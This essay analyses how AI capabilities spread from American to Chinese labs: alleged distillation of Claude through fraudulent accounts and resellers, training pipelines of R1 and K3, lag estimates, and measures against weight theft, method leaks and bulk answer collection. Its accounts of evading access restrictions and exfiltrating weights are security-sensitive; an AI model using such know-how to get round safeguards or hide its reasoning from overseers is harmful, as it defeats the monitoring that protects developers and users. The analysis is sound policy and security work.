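DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It first tried reinforcement learning without giving the model any worked examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved its AIME score from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent, though its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

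For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with a few thousand worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the improved model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples and added 200,000 examples of other kinds. It then trained V3 on all of them and finished with more reinforcement learning. Answers from other developers' models could have entered the training data at several points, but R1-Zero shows that DeepSeek did not need a teacher model's reasoning to get a strong reasoning model.

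DeepSeek may have trained V3 on other models' answers by accident. In material published with the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, the company said it had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models.

Moonshot AI followed a longer sequence for K3. After the initial training on text and images, it fine-tuned the model on examples and then used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialised versions, which covered general, agentic and coding work at different levels of reasoning effort. It combined these by on-policy distillation, in which a student model makes its own attempts and the teachers, here the nine versions, score them token by token. This avoids much of the problem with long tasks, and Moonshot could do it because it owned the teachers. Moonshot trained the agents in 51 million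 sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), according to CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

Moonshot has published the method and the weights but not the training data, so outsiders cannot check how many of the fine-tuning examples came from Claude.

### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter dated June 10, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million between April 22 and June 5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that these exchanges came through almost 25,000 accounts.

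Together that makes at least 44.8 million exchanges, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. The figures for the four companies add up to slightly more, 45.35 million, because Anthropic rounded its February total down. All these figures come from Anthropic's own counts.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the companies got access mainly through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. It traced the requests to the companies through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The requests mostly targeted Claude's coding, reasoning and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

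In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse six companies of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The six are the four that Anthropic had named, plus StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development rather than a supplement to it.

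The Chinese embassy had already called a similar White House accusation "pure slander" in April, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai interprets the dispute as an American attempt to keep both access to frontier AI and the competition around it in line with American interests. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's letter. DeepSeek's statement about OpenAI's outputs is the closest thing to a specific denial, but it concerns V3's initial training and came before the accusations of 2026.

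### The dates in the advisory

The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and R1 followed on January 20, 2025. At least eight of the twelve did not exist then:

- **Anthropic:** Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Sonnet 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (August) and Sonnet 4.5 (September).
- **Google:** the previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash (spring 2025).
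- **xAI:** Grok 4 (July 2025).
- **OpenAI:** GPT-5, whose full version name, listed in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), gives its date as August 7, 2025.

Two more names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match any OpenAI product. If the agencies mean the small versions of GPT-4.1, those came out in April 2025. So GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only named models that DeepSeek could certainly have used for the original V3 and R1, and neither was a reasoning model. Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period when the agencies say the distillation happened.

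The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated both models in 2025 and kept the V3 name for releases until the end of that year, so it could have used Sonnet 4.5 for one of those. But then the list doesn't explain how the original R1 came so close to OpenAI's o1, then the leading reasoning model. The list omits o1, even though OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting its hidden reasoning. OpenAI also told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. OpenAI's accusations are more relevant to R1 than most of the models on the list are, but it has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge how much DeepSeek gained.

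The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, notes that the figure covers the base model but not earlier research, and puts the reinforcement learning for R1 at another $294,000. But buying answers would have added little if Anthropic's count of 150,000 exchanges between DeepSeek and Claude is right. Even at 25,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $56,000. DeepSeek saved a much larger sum by not having to develop such a model itself.

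### What Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5

The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. K3 launched 37 days after Fable 5, but Moonshot had less time than that to extract the data, because Fable 5 was available for only about 18 of those days. Anthropic disabled the model for all customers three days after its release because the US government had ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic restored access on July 1, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

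A company collecting 640,000 exchanges a day, the average in Alibaba's alleged campaign, could have gathered 11.5 million in 18 days. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would bring the total to between 115 and 290 billion tokens. These would have cost at most about $14 million at Fable 5's list price of $50 per million output tokens, less than 1% of the $2 billion Moonshot had raised in May.

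Training on the data would also have been quick. Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each parameter in use, and K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time. At 40 percent of their top speed, 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips could train on 200 billion tokens in about two days.

Moonshot would have found it much harder to build the rest of K3 around Fable 5. It could not have done the initial training of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in five weeks, so that training must have started earlier. In Moonshot's published sequence, fine-tuning on examples also comes before the reinforcement learning of the nine specialised versions, so answers collected in July would have left two weeks at most for everything after fine-tuning. Fable 5 could have improved K3 late in its training, especially at particular tasks, but it can't account for most of what K3 can do. Moonshot would have had far more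 time to use the older Claude and GPT models that the agencies also list.

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes K3's uneven results as a possible sign of distillation, because the model trails the leaders much further in hacking and mathematics than on popular benchmarks. A distilled model might well be weak where it had few answers to learn from, and Fable 5 redirects requests about hacking to a weaker model. But a company that spent most of its reinforcement learning on coding and office work could get similar results without distillation.

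### How much data the exchanges amount to

Whether forty-five million exchanges is a lot of data depends on the stage of training. The table applies Lambert's assumption to each company and compares the result with the 20 billion tokens his team used to fine-tune Olmo 3.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, in billions | Multiple of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 | 0.1–0.2 |
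| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 | 1.7–4.3 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 | 6.5–16 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 | 14–36 |

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens (*Kimi K2 Technical Report*, 2025) and the next version, Kimi K2.5, on about 15 trillion more (*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, 2026). Moonshot's exchanges with Claude would make up at most 0.3 percent of that total, so almost everything these models learned about language and the world came from elsewhere. But the same exchanges would provide several times as much fine-tuning data as Olmo 3 needed.

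Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect, and suspects they came from a small team whose work most of the company didn't know about. That may be right, but the number alone doesn't prove it. DeepSeek's own fine-tuning set for R1 had only about 800,000 examples. The choice of examples can also matter more than their number, and Muennighoff and colleagues got a large improvement from 1,000.

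The counts could also understate the total, since they cover only the activity that one American company, Anthropic, detected and attributed. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the answers were used to train a finished model.

### The sceptics' case

Lambert accepts that Chinese companies distil and that it helps them. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, he and Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect say that a teacher model's answers are useful mainly for early fine-tuning, and that the strongest abilities come later, from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. Lambert guesses that distillation might gain a company a few months in a particular area, but he doesn't think it explains how Chinese models have stayed close to the frontier in general.

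Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that reinforcement learning can improve even a model that starts out weak. A developer without a teacher could have its model try each problem many times and train it on the successful attempts, though this would take extra compute. By this account, designing varied tasks with reliable scoring that the model can't exploit is harder, and a teacher's answers don't provide such tasks.

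Beren, whose own company also distils, adds that American laboratories do something similar when they pay experts to write solutions. Chinese companies could hire experts too, but buying answers from a model is cheaper and easier.

The technology writer Ben Thompson argues that distillation becomes more valuable as reinforcement learning grows, because a strong American model can grade a student model's attempts. Lambert replies that this would be far too slow and expensive, since a large run involves tens of millions of attempts. The expense may be a smaller obstacle than he suggests. If Fable 5 read 20,000 tokens for each of 30 million attempts, the list price would be about $6 million, though long agentic tasks could cost ten times as much. Speed and secrecy are bigger problems, because a single training run would need about as many requests as the largest campaign Anthropic has reported.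 Anthropic caught DeepSeek using Claude as a grader, but Lambert thinks it very unlikely that DeepSeek did so during a live training run.

Training on a strong model's answers doesn't guarantee a strong model. Lambert says that researchers who compare teacher models often find that the strongest one doesn't produce the best training data, and nobody knows quite why. He and Brand also point out that if distillation were enough to build a model like K3, anyone could now match K3 by training on its answers, but nobody has.

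Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, by the investor Kevin Xu, distinguishes companies that have come to depend on distillation from those that don't need it, a distinction largely missing from the agencies' advisory. Xu expects that losing access would set some companies back temporarily, and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with their own data.

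The sceptics have an interest in the outcome, since many of them build open models and oppose restrictions on distillation. Anthropic and the American government have interests on the other side. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, and it argues that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are. The trouble the companies took to get the answers is also evidence that the answers were useful to them.

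But the agencies' claim is about how much the companies depend on distillation, and the evidence they give is mainly the size and sophistication of the campaigns. Because answers are cheap, a company can run a huge campaign without depending on distillation. The public evidence supports the more modest conclusion that distillation is a valuable shortcut in fine-tuning, especially for companies short of compute. Lambert himself describes it as a way to get more compute, because someone else's chips have done the work of producing each answer.

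### An experiment that would settle it

Brand describes an experiment that would fine-tune two copies of the same pretrained model, one on answers from the latest Claude and the other on the same amount of text from an open model two generations older, and measure the difference between them. Nobody has published this comparison, and he doubts that a Chinese company ever will, because it would have to reveal how it got Claude's reasoning.

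Researchers could run a fuller test by adding a copy that learned only from its own successful attempts, then giving every copy the same reinforcement learning. They could test the copies before and after that stage, including on long tasks in which something goes wrong halfway. Anthropic could run the experiment without breaking anyone's terms by using Claude as the teacher and an open-weight Chinese model as the student.

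The most useful result would be the extra compute the other copies needed to match the one that learned from Claude. If they needed 10% more, cutting off access to American models would barely slow a Chinese developer. If they needed ten times as much, access to Claude would be worth more to that developer than most of the chips it could smuggle.

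## How far behind the followers are now

How many months the followers trail the leader reflects both their copying and their original research. Estimates of this lag published since October 2025 range from three months to about ten, mostly because they measure different things.

### From scores to months

A follower's calendar lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current best score. Finding it requires a test that can measure models of very different ages, and few benchmarks can. A test that challenges the newest models was far too hard for those of 2023, and one that suited those older models is now too easy to tell the best apart.

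Epoch AI gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the distance between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so no model needs a score on every benchmark. To fix the scale, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

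Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on April 20, 2026 and scores 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores just below that, and the first model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on November 18, 2025 and scores 153.5. K2.6 was therefore five months behind when it came out. The day before, Moonshot's best model was still K2.5, which scores 148.2, and GPT-5 had passed that score more than eight months earlier. The release cut Moonshot's lag from over eight months to five, but the lag then began to grow again by a day every day, so an average over many days is more informative than a figure from launch week.

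The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives K2.6 a range of 148 to 159 and Gemini 3 Pro a range of 151 to 161. To allow for this, Epoch re-estimates the index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the estimates. If K2.6 counted as level with both Gemini 3 Pro and December's GPT-5.2 under that rule, its lag would shrink to about two and a half months.

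The rule also has a large effect on the averages. For January to May 2026, it puts open-weight models four months behind, but requiring the open model's estimate to be higher puts them six months behind. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points over the same period, which Epoch compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore closer to the shortest lag that the noise in the scores allows than to the most likely lag.

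### The main estimates

Two government bodies also test Chinese models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares them with American models in several fields. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models' hacking ability. Epoch collects its own results on a page about open-weight models.

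| Date | Who trails whom | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open-weight models behind the best models, since 2023 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Data to December 2025 | Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier | about 8 | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed ones, since January | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
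| July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models, in hacking | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models, in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Open-weight models, in hacking | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

The newest estimate is also the least favorable to China. On November 27, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. Seven weeks earlier, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) reported that the performance gap had fallen to about 3 percent, the lowest on record. The two claims are compatible, because test scores can converge while the lag in months grows.

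Some of the disagreement in the table comes from comparing different groups. Open-weight models include American ones such as Meta's Llama, and Chinese models include closed ones such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Until about mid-2024, Llama kept the open-weight group closer to the frontier than Chinese companies were. The best open models now come mostly from China, so the two groups largely overlap, but an average that starts in 2023 still includes the period when they did not.

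### Public and private tests

An analysis of 17 benchmarks from 2026 found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones but only 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. Anyone can download the questions of a public benchmark, while the owners of a private one keep them secret.

The lag is the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model first passing it, measured at a series of scores usually 5 percentage points apart. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The lag was smallest around then and has since grown on both kinds of benchmark.

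The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open models train more heavily towards public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Either would make their models look more capable on those tests than they are on unfamiliar work. Epoch lists this as one reason its own estimate may be too low.

The figure from private tests may be somewhat too high, though. People who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies so that the developer doesn't see their questions, and some of these companies run the models badly. The private tests also cover different skills from the public ones, and they include all three of the reasoning benchmarks in the analysis. But a customer with a new problem is in much the same position as the owner of a private test, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to practical work.

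### Different lags for the same model

A single model's lag can vary from test to test. The table shows how many months two Chinese open-weight models trailed on different tests when they were released.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI: several fields combined | about 8 | about 6 |
| AISI: short hacking tasks | 5 | 4 |
| AISI: a long attack on a simulated company network | at least 7 | just under 7 |

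The six-month figure for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is based on CAISI (2026), which judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. AISI's simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Both models did worse on it than on short tasks, as would be expected if small errors accumulate. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or long-range planning.

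AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July and, in an assessment published by CAISI, found it well below the leading American models. On the simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. The other test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The best models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while K3 did not do so in any.

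The assessment doesn't give the lag in months, but AISI's earlier results put an upper limit on it. GLM-5.2 had done about as well on the simulated attack as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. K3 got further, so it was less than eight months behind on that test. Axios reported that K3 had no lag in front-end coding as measured by Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, because it beat Fable 5 there.

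In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it came close to American models. In October Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the frontier by six to seven months, which, counted back from August, puts it level with the frontier of January or February. In April two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. GLM-5.3 had apparently not matched them, and AISI had warned that the short lags it found earlier did not show whether open models would.

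A follower half a year behind the leader can still be dangerous. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Nearly all these estimates count from public releases. If each side's delay is the time between having a model and releasing it, then

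real lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

The public lag equals the real lag only if the leader and the follower wait equally long before releasing what they have developed. If the leader waits four months and the follower waits one, a public lag of seven months means a real lag of ten.

OpenAI's o3 shows how much the delay before a model's release can matter. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. It was the first model to score as high on the ECI as DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out in December 2025. That was seven and a half months after o3's release but more than eleven months after its announcement. The second figure somewhat overstates the lag, because OpenAI changed o3 before releasing it.

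Followers also delay releasing their models, but the known delays are short, such as Z.ai's two weeks. They have a reason to release quickly, since a model that trails the frontier loses its appeal sooner. The leader has more to gain from using its best model internally or sharing it only with chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The real lag is therefore probably longer than the lag between public releases, though nobody outside the laboratories can say by how much.

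### The gap among American laboratories

American companies are much closer to each other than to their Chinese rivals, though people worry less about leaks between American companies. The next table uses the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 and counts each lag from the first model to reach the same score.

| Developer | Model | Released in 2026 | ECI | Lag at release, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
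| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19 | 156.6 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 156.2 | 1.8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 8 | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 20 | 151.6 | 5.0 |

The top score passed between OpenAI and Google four times from November 2025 to March 2026, ending with OpenAI. The ranges around the scores overlap so much that their order is uncertain. Anthropic may not be behind at all, because it already had Mythos Preview when it released Opus 4.7.

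Leaks could explain this closeness. The companies hire from one another, and California law does little to stop them. But they also have similar amounts of money and compute, so they could reach similar results at similar times without learning from each other.

Meta's recovery shows how hard it is to separate the effect of knowledge gained from rivals from the effect of spending. Its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, was nearly seven months behind by Epoch AI's scores from that autumn. A year later, Muse Spark was about two months behind. In the meantime Meta had hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and spent enormous sums on data centres, and either could have closed much of the gap.

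### Do developers catch up by copying the leader?

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) looks for patterns in how developers catch up, using Arena's ratings of 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. On this scale, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64 percent of the votes between them.

From July 2024 to September 2026, the rating gap between the leading model and the tenth shrank by 53 percent, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth shrank by 66 percent. The lag in months has not necessarily halved, because once most answers are good, voters may struggle to tell which model is better, and the ratings will converge even if the lag stays the same.

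The researchers then examined 106 times when one of 12 developers replaced its best model. In each of eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, they compared how much the new model improved on the old one with how far the old one had trailed the best rival. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement.

That looks like imitation, but a gap can be large either because the developer is weak in a category or because a rival is unusually strong. To separate these, Raman and colleagues estimated how the new model's rating depends on each:

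new rating = 0.363 × old rating − 0.078 × best rival's rating + adjustments

The second number is slightly negative. It should be positive if developers caught up by copying whoever led a category, because a stronger rival would then predict a stronger new model. Its standard error is 0.116, so plausible values run from about −0.31 to +0.15. Within that range, a rival 10 points stronger would add at most 1.5 points to the new model's score. The developer's own weakness matters more. If its old model was 10 points below its usual standard in a category, the next one was only 3.6 points below.

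Developers therefore seem to improve most in areas they have neglected, where easy gains remain. They also keep some of their own strengths and weaknesses. For example, Anthropic's models were consistently weaker in the general English category than their overall strength would predict. Such differences should fade if everyone copied one leader completely.

These results are evidence against a narrow kind of imitation, in which developers chase whichever rival leads a category, but they are much weaker evidence about diffusion in general. The adjustments remove anything that lifts all developers in the same quarter, so they would hide a training method that spread to everyone at once. The rival's rating also dates from just before the new model's release, while a developer that copied something probably began months earlier. And a company that distils a strong model may improve in every category,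 even those where the strong model doesn't lead.

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers another explanation that doesn't depend on copying, which is that Z.ai is very good at building models. The company was founded in 2019, and the first GLM model appeared in March 2021, well before ChatGPT. But skill and copying are hard to separate, since the most skilled followers can also make the best use of what leaks.

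### What a steady lag says about diffusion

The leader's score has risen by about 33 points since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and in Epoch's data to the end of 2025 the Chinese lag never exceeded 14 months. No American company has yet escaped its followers in the way that Bostrom and Kokotajlo thought possible. But a steady lag does not show that leaks are what kept the followers close. In the simple equation for the gap, a lag of seven months could arise in any of these ways:

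| Follower's own research speed, as a share of the leader's | How long secrets last on average | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 7 |
| Half | 14 months | 7 |
| Equal, after starting seven months late | Forever | 7 |

In the first case, stopping all leaks would halt the follower. In the last it would change nothing.

Evidence about the followers' resources helps to choose between them. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, and came within 2 points of it less than six months later. If better algorithms make compute 2.8 times as effective each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, ordinary progress in that time would have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.6. The rest of the difference could come from Moonshot's own engineering, from knowledge it got from others, or from an error in the figure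 for GPT-5, which Epoch labels speculative. Because Moonshot used so much less compute, the last row of the table is hard to believe unless Chinese laboratories are far more efficient than American ones. Some diffusion is therefore likely, but its share is unknown.

Even if the lag in months stays the same, the leader's lead in capability can grow. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the top ECI score rose by about 0.8 points a month, and from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro by about 1.1. A seven-month lag therefore equalled roughly 6 points at the earlier pace and nearly 8 at the later one. People still did much of the research over those years, so the record is weak evidence of whether followers could keep up once AI does most of it.

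We would learn more about how knowledge spreads from a sudden change in one route than from another year of steady lags. If American companies blocked distillation and the Chinese lag grew while access to chips stayed the same, distillation must have done much to keep the lag short. But Ahmed lists both export controls and the crackdown on distillation among the current pressures on Chinese laboratories, so if the lag does reach nine months, it will be hard to tell which was responsible.

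## How a leader can limit leaks, and what that costs

A leader can keep its lead longer by slowing leaks. But weights, methods and answers leak in different ways, so a measure that protects one may not protect the others. Many measures also slow the leader down.

### Protecting the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts and proposes five security levels, each defined by the strongest attack it should stop.

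| Level | Attackers | Scale of the attack | Example of a protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Password rules and two-step login |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
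| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | The strongest states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A network cut off from the outside world |

In 2024, RAND considered level 5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND based the levels on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the upper ones. Some thought level 3 would keep out every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

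A model's weights are so large that limiting outgoing traffic can make them slow to steal. Suppose a laboratory has a closed model as large as Kimi K3, whose weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. A cluster that writes 10,000 tokens a second sends out about 40 kilobytes of text a second. If hardware capped outgoing traffic at that rate, sending out the weights would take over a year. Anthropic has said that it restricts outgoing traffic for this reason. But the limit has to cover every machine that holds a copy, including those that researchers use, and researchers move far more data than customers do. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work at all and whether they would get in the way of legitimate use.

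Laboratories don't publicly state which level they have reached, as a speaker pointed out in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Anthropic adopted its own standard with the release of Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The standard covered attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not by states that specifically target the company. That is roughly the range of attackers in RAND's level 3.

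Anthropic revised its safety policy in 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now recommends level 4 to the whole industry. But according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind.

While developing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its security processes that it thought tolerable for that model but not for more capable ones. In November it delayed training its next model, partly to protect the weights better. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no security incident had prompted the delay.

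Harris and Harris (2025) write in *America's Superintelligence Project* that insiders at leading laboratories told them foreign states were already stealing model weights regularly, though they add that most laboratories have since improved their security somewhat. The insiders are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the claim. If Chinese developers did get the weights, they made little visible use of them, since their public models stayed months behind. But a government could keep a stolen model for its own use, so the lag in public models doesn't rule out theft.

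### Protecting methods

A sentence describing a new training method takes up about 300 bytes, and the weights in the example are nearly five billion times larger. No limit on traffic will stop the sentence from leaking, and a researcher can leave the building and remember it without having written it down.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's five levels to such ideas after consulting 20 experts. They list 44 ways an attacker could obtain an idea, from bribery to reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about people, including employees who give something away in casual conversation or at a conference. A complicated training system is harder to steal, because it may involve tens of thousands of lines of code. But the researchers found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy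 it is to defend. Workshop participants thought the attention mechanism behind the transformer, for example, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

The simplest protection is to publish less. When Bostrom examined openness in AI in 2017, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. By April 2025, according to the Financial Times, Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. An embargo helps only if the method doesn't get out some other way. If methods leak through other routes at 10 percent a month, rivals will have learned about 45 percent of them before the papers appear.

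A laboratory can also divide its knowledge among its staff, so that nobody who leaves can take all of it. Suppose 1,000 employees know all of a laboratory's methods. If it splits them into ten groups of 100 and gives each group a tenth of the methods, a defector can take only that tenth. But only about 10 percent of the possible pairs of colleagues can still discuss their methods freely, which prevents conversations in which one team's result would solve another team's problem.

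RAND's higher levels make these divisions stricter. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with code names, labels on documents and a ban on using personal devices for research. Level 4 adds encryption between compartments, restrictions on foreign travel and a duty to report certain relationships. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff need a security clearance or something similar. They can't work on the secret methods from home, and may have to live on site.

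Experts with a background in intelligence mostly thought that shielded rooms and similar physical measures were essential for keeping secrets from states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Few denied that strict security is expensive, and they disagreed mainly about whether a company's secrets are valuable enough to justify the expense.

AI tools can undo the divisions, because a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show engineers methods they aren't allowed to see. Restricting the assistant would hinder much of the coding at Anthropic, where Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into production, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

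### Protecting answers

A company that sells a model can't keep the model's answers secret, but it can make them harder to collect in bulk. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that companies watch for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use as much as their plan allows. They also advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make them less useful as training data. Finally, they recommend sharing intelligence with cloud providers and resellers, since a campaign spread over many services may look harmless to each of them.

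Altering answers is risky because even an accurate detector will catch many honest customers. Suppose 25,000 of a company's 10 million accounts belong to distillers, and the detector flags 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the others. It will flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and nearly 100,000 honest ones. A customer blocked by mistake can complain, but one who gets slightly worse answers may never find out why, which is a serious problem if the answers concern medicine or the safety of a bridge.

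Detection works best against the largest campaigns. It could make it hard for a rival to use a leading model to grade millions of attempts during training. It is much less likely to catch someone collecting a small set of carefully chosen examples, and Muennighoff and colleagues showed that 1,000 such examples can be enough to improve a model considerably.

Hiding a model's reasoning also gives only partial protection, because student models can still learn from summaries and visible actions. It also hurts people who aren't trying to copy the model. Customers can't easily tell whether the model reached its conclusion by a sound argument, and outside safety researchers lose one of the best ways to notice that a model is planning something it shouldn't.

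### Releasing models later

A leader can prevent distillation of a model by not letting outsiders use it. Anthropic said it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's skill at hacking. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The restriction also kept distillers away from models of that class until Fable 5 went on sale two months later.

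Anthropic went further in November and paused the general release of new frontier models. It again cited safety, saying it wanted protective measures to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Both decisions make it harder for rivals to learn from the company's best work, though it doesn't present either as a way to protect its lead.

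Postponing training gives followers time to catch up, whereas a leader that stops releasing models but continues its research may pull further ahead without outsiders noticing. Anthropic's training delay will last at least six weeks, and could last longer if Amodei is not satisfied with the progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lag, but Anthropic should lose less than that because it is continuing research on a smaller scale.

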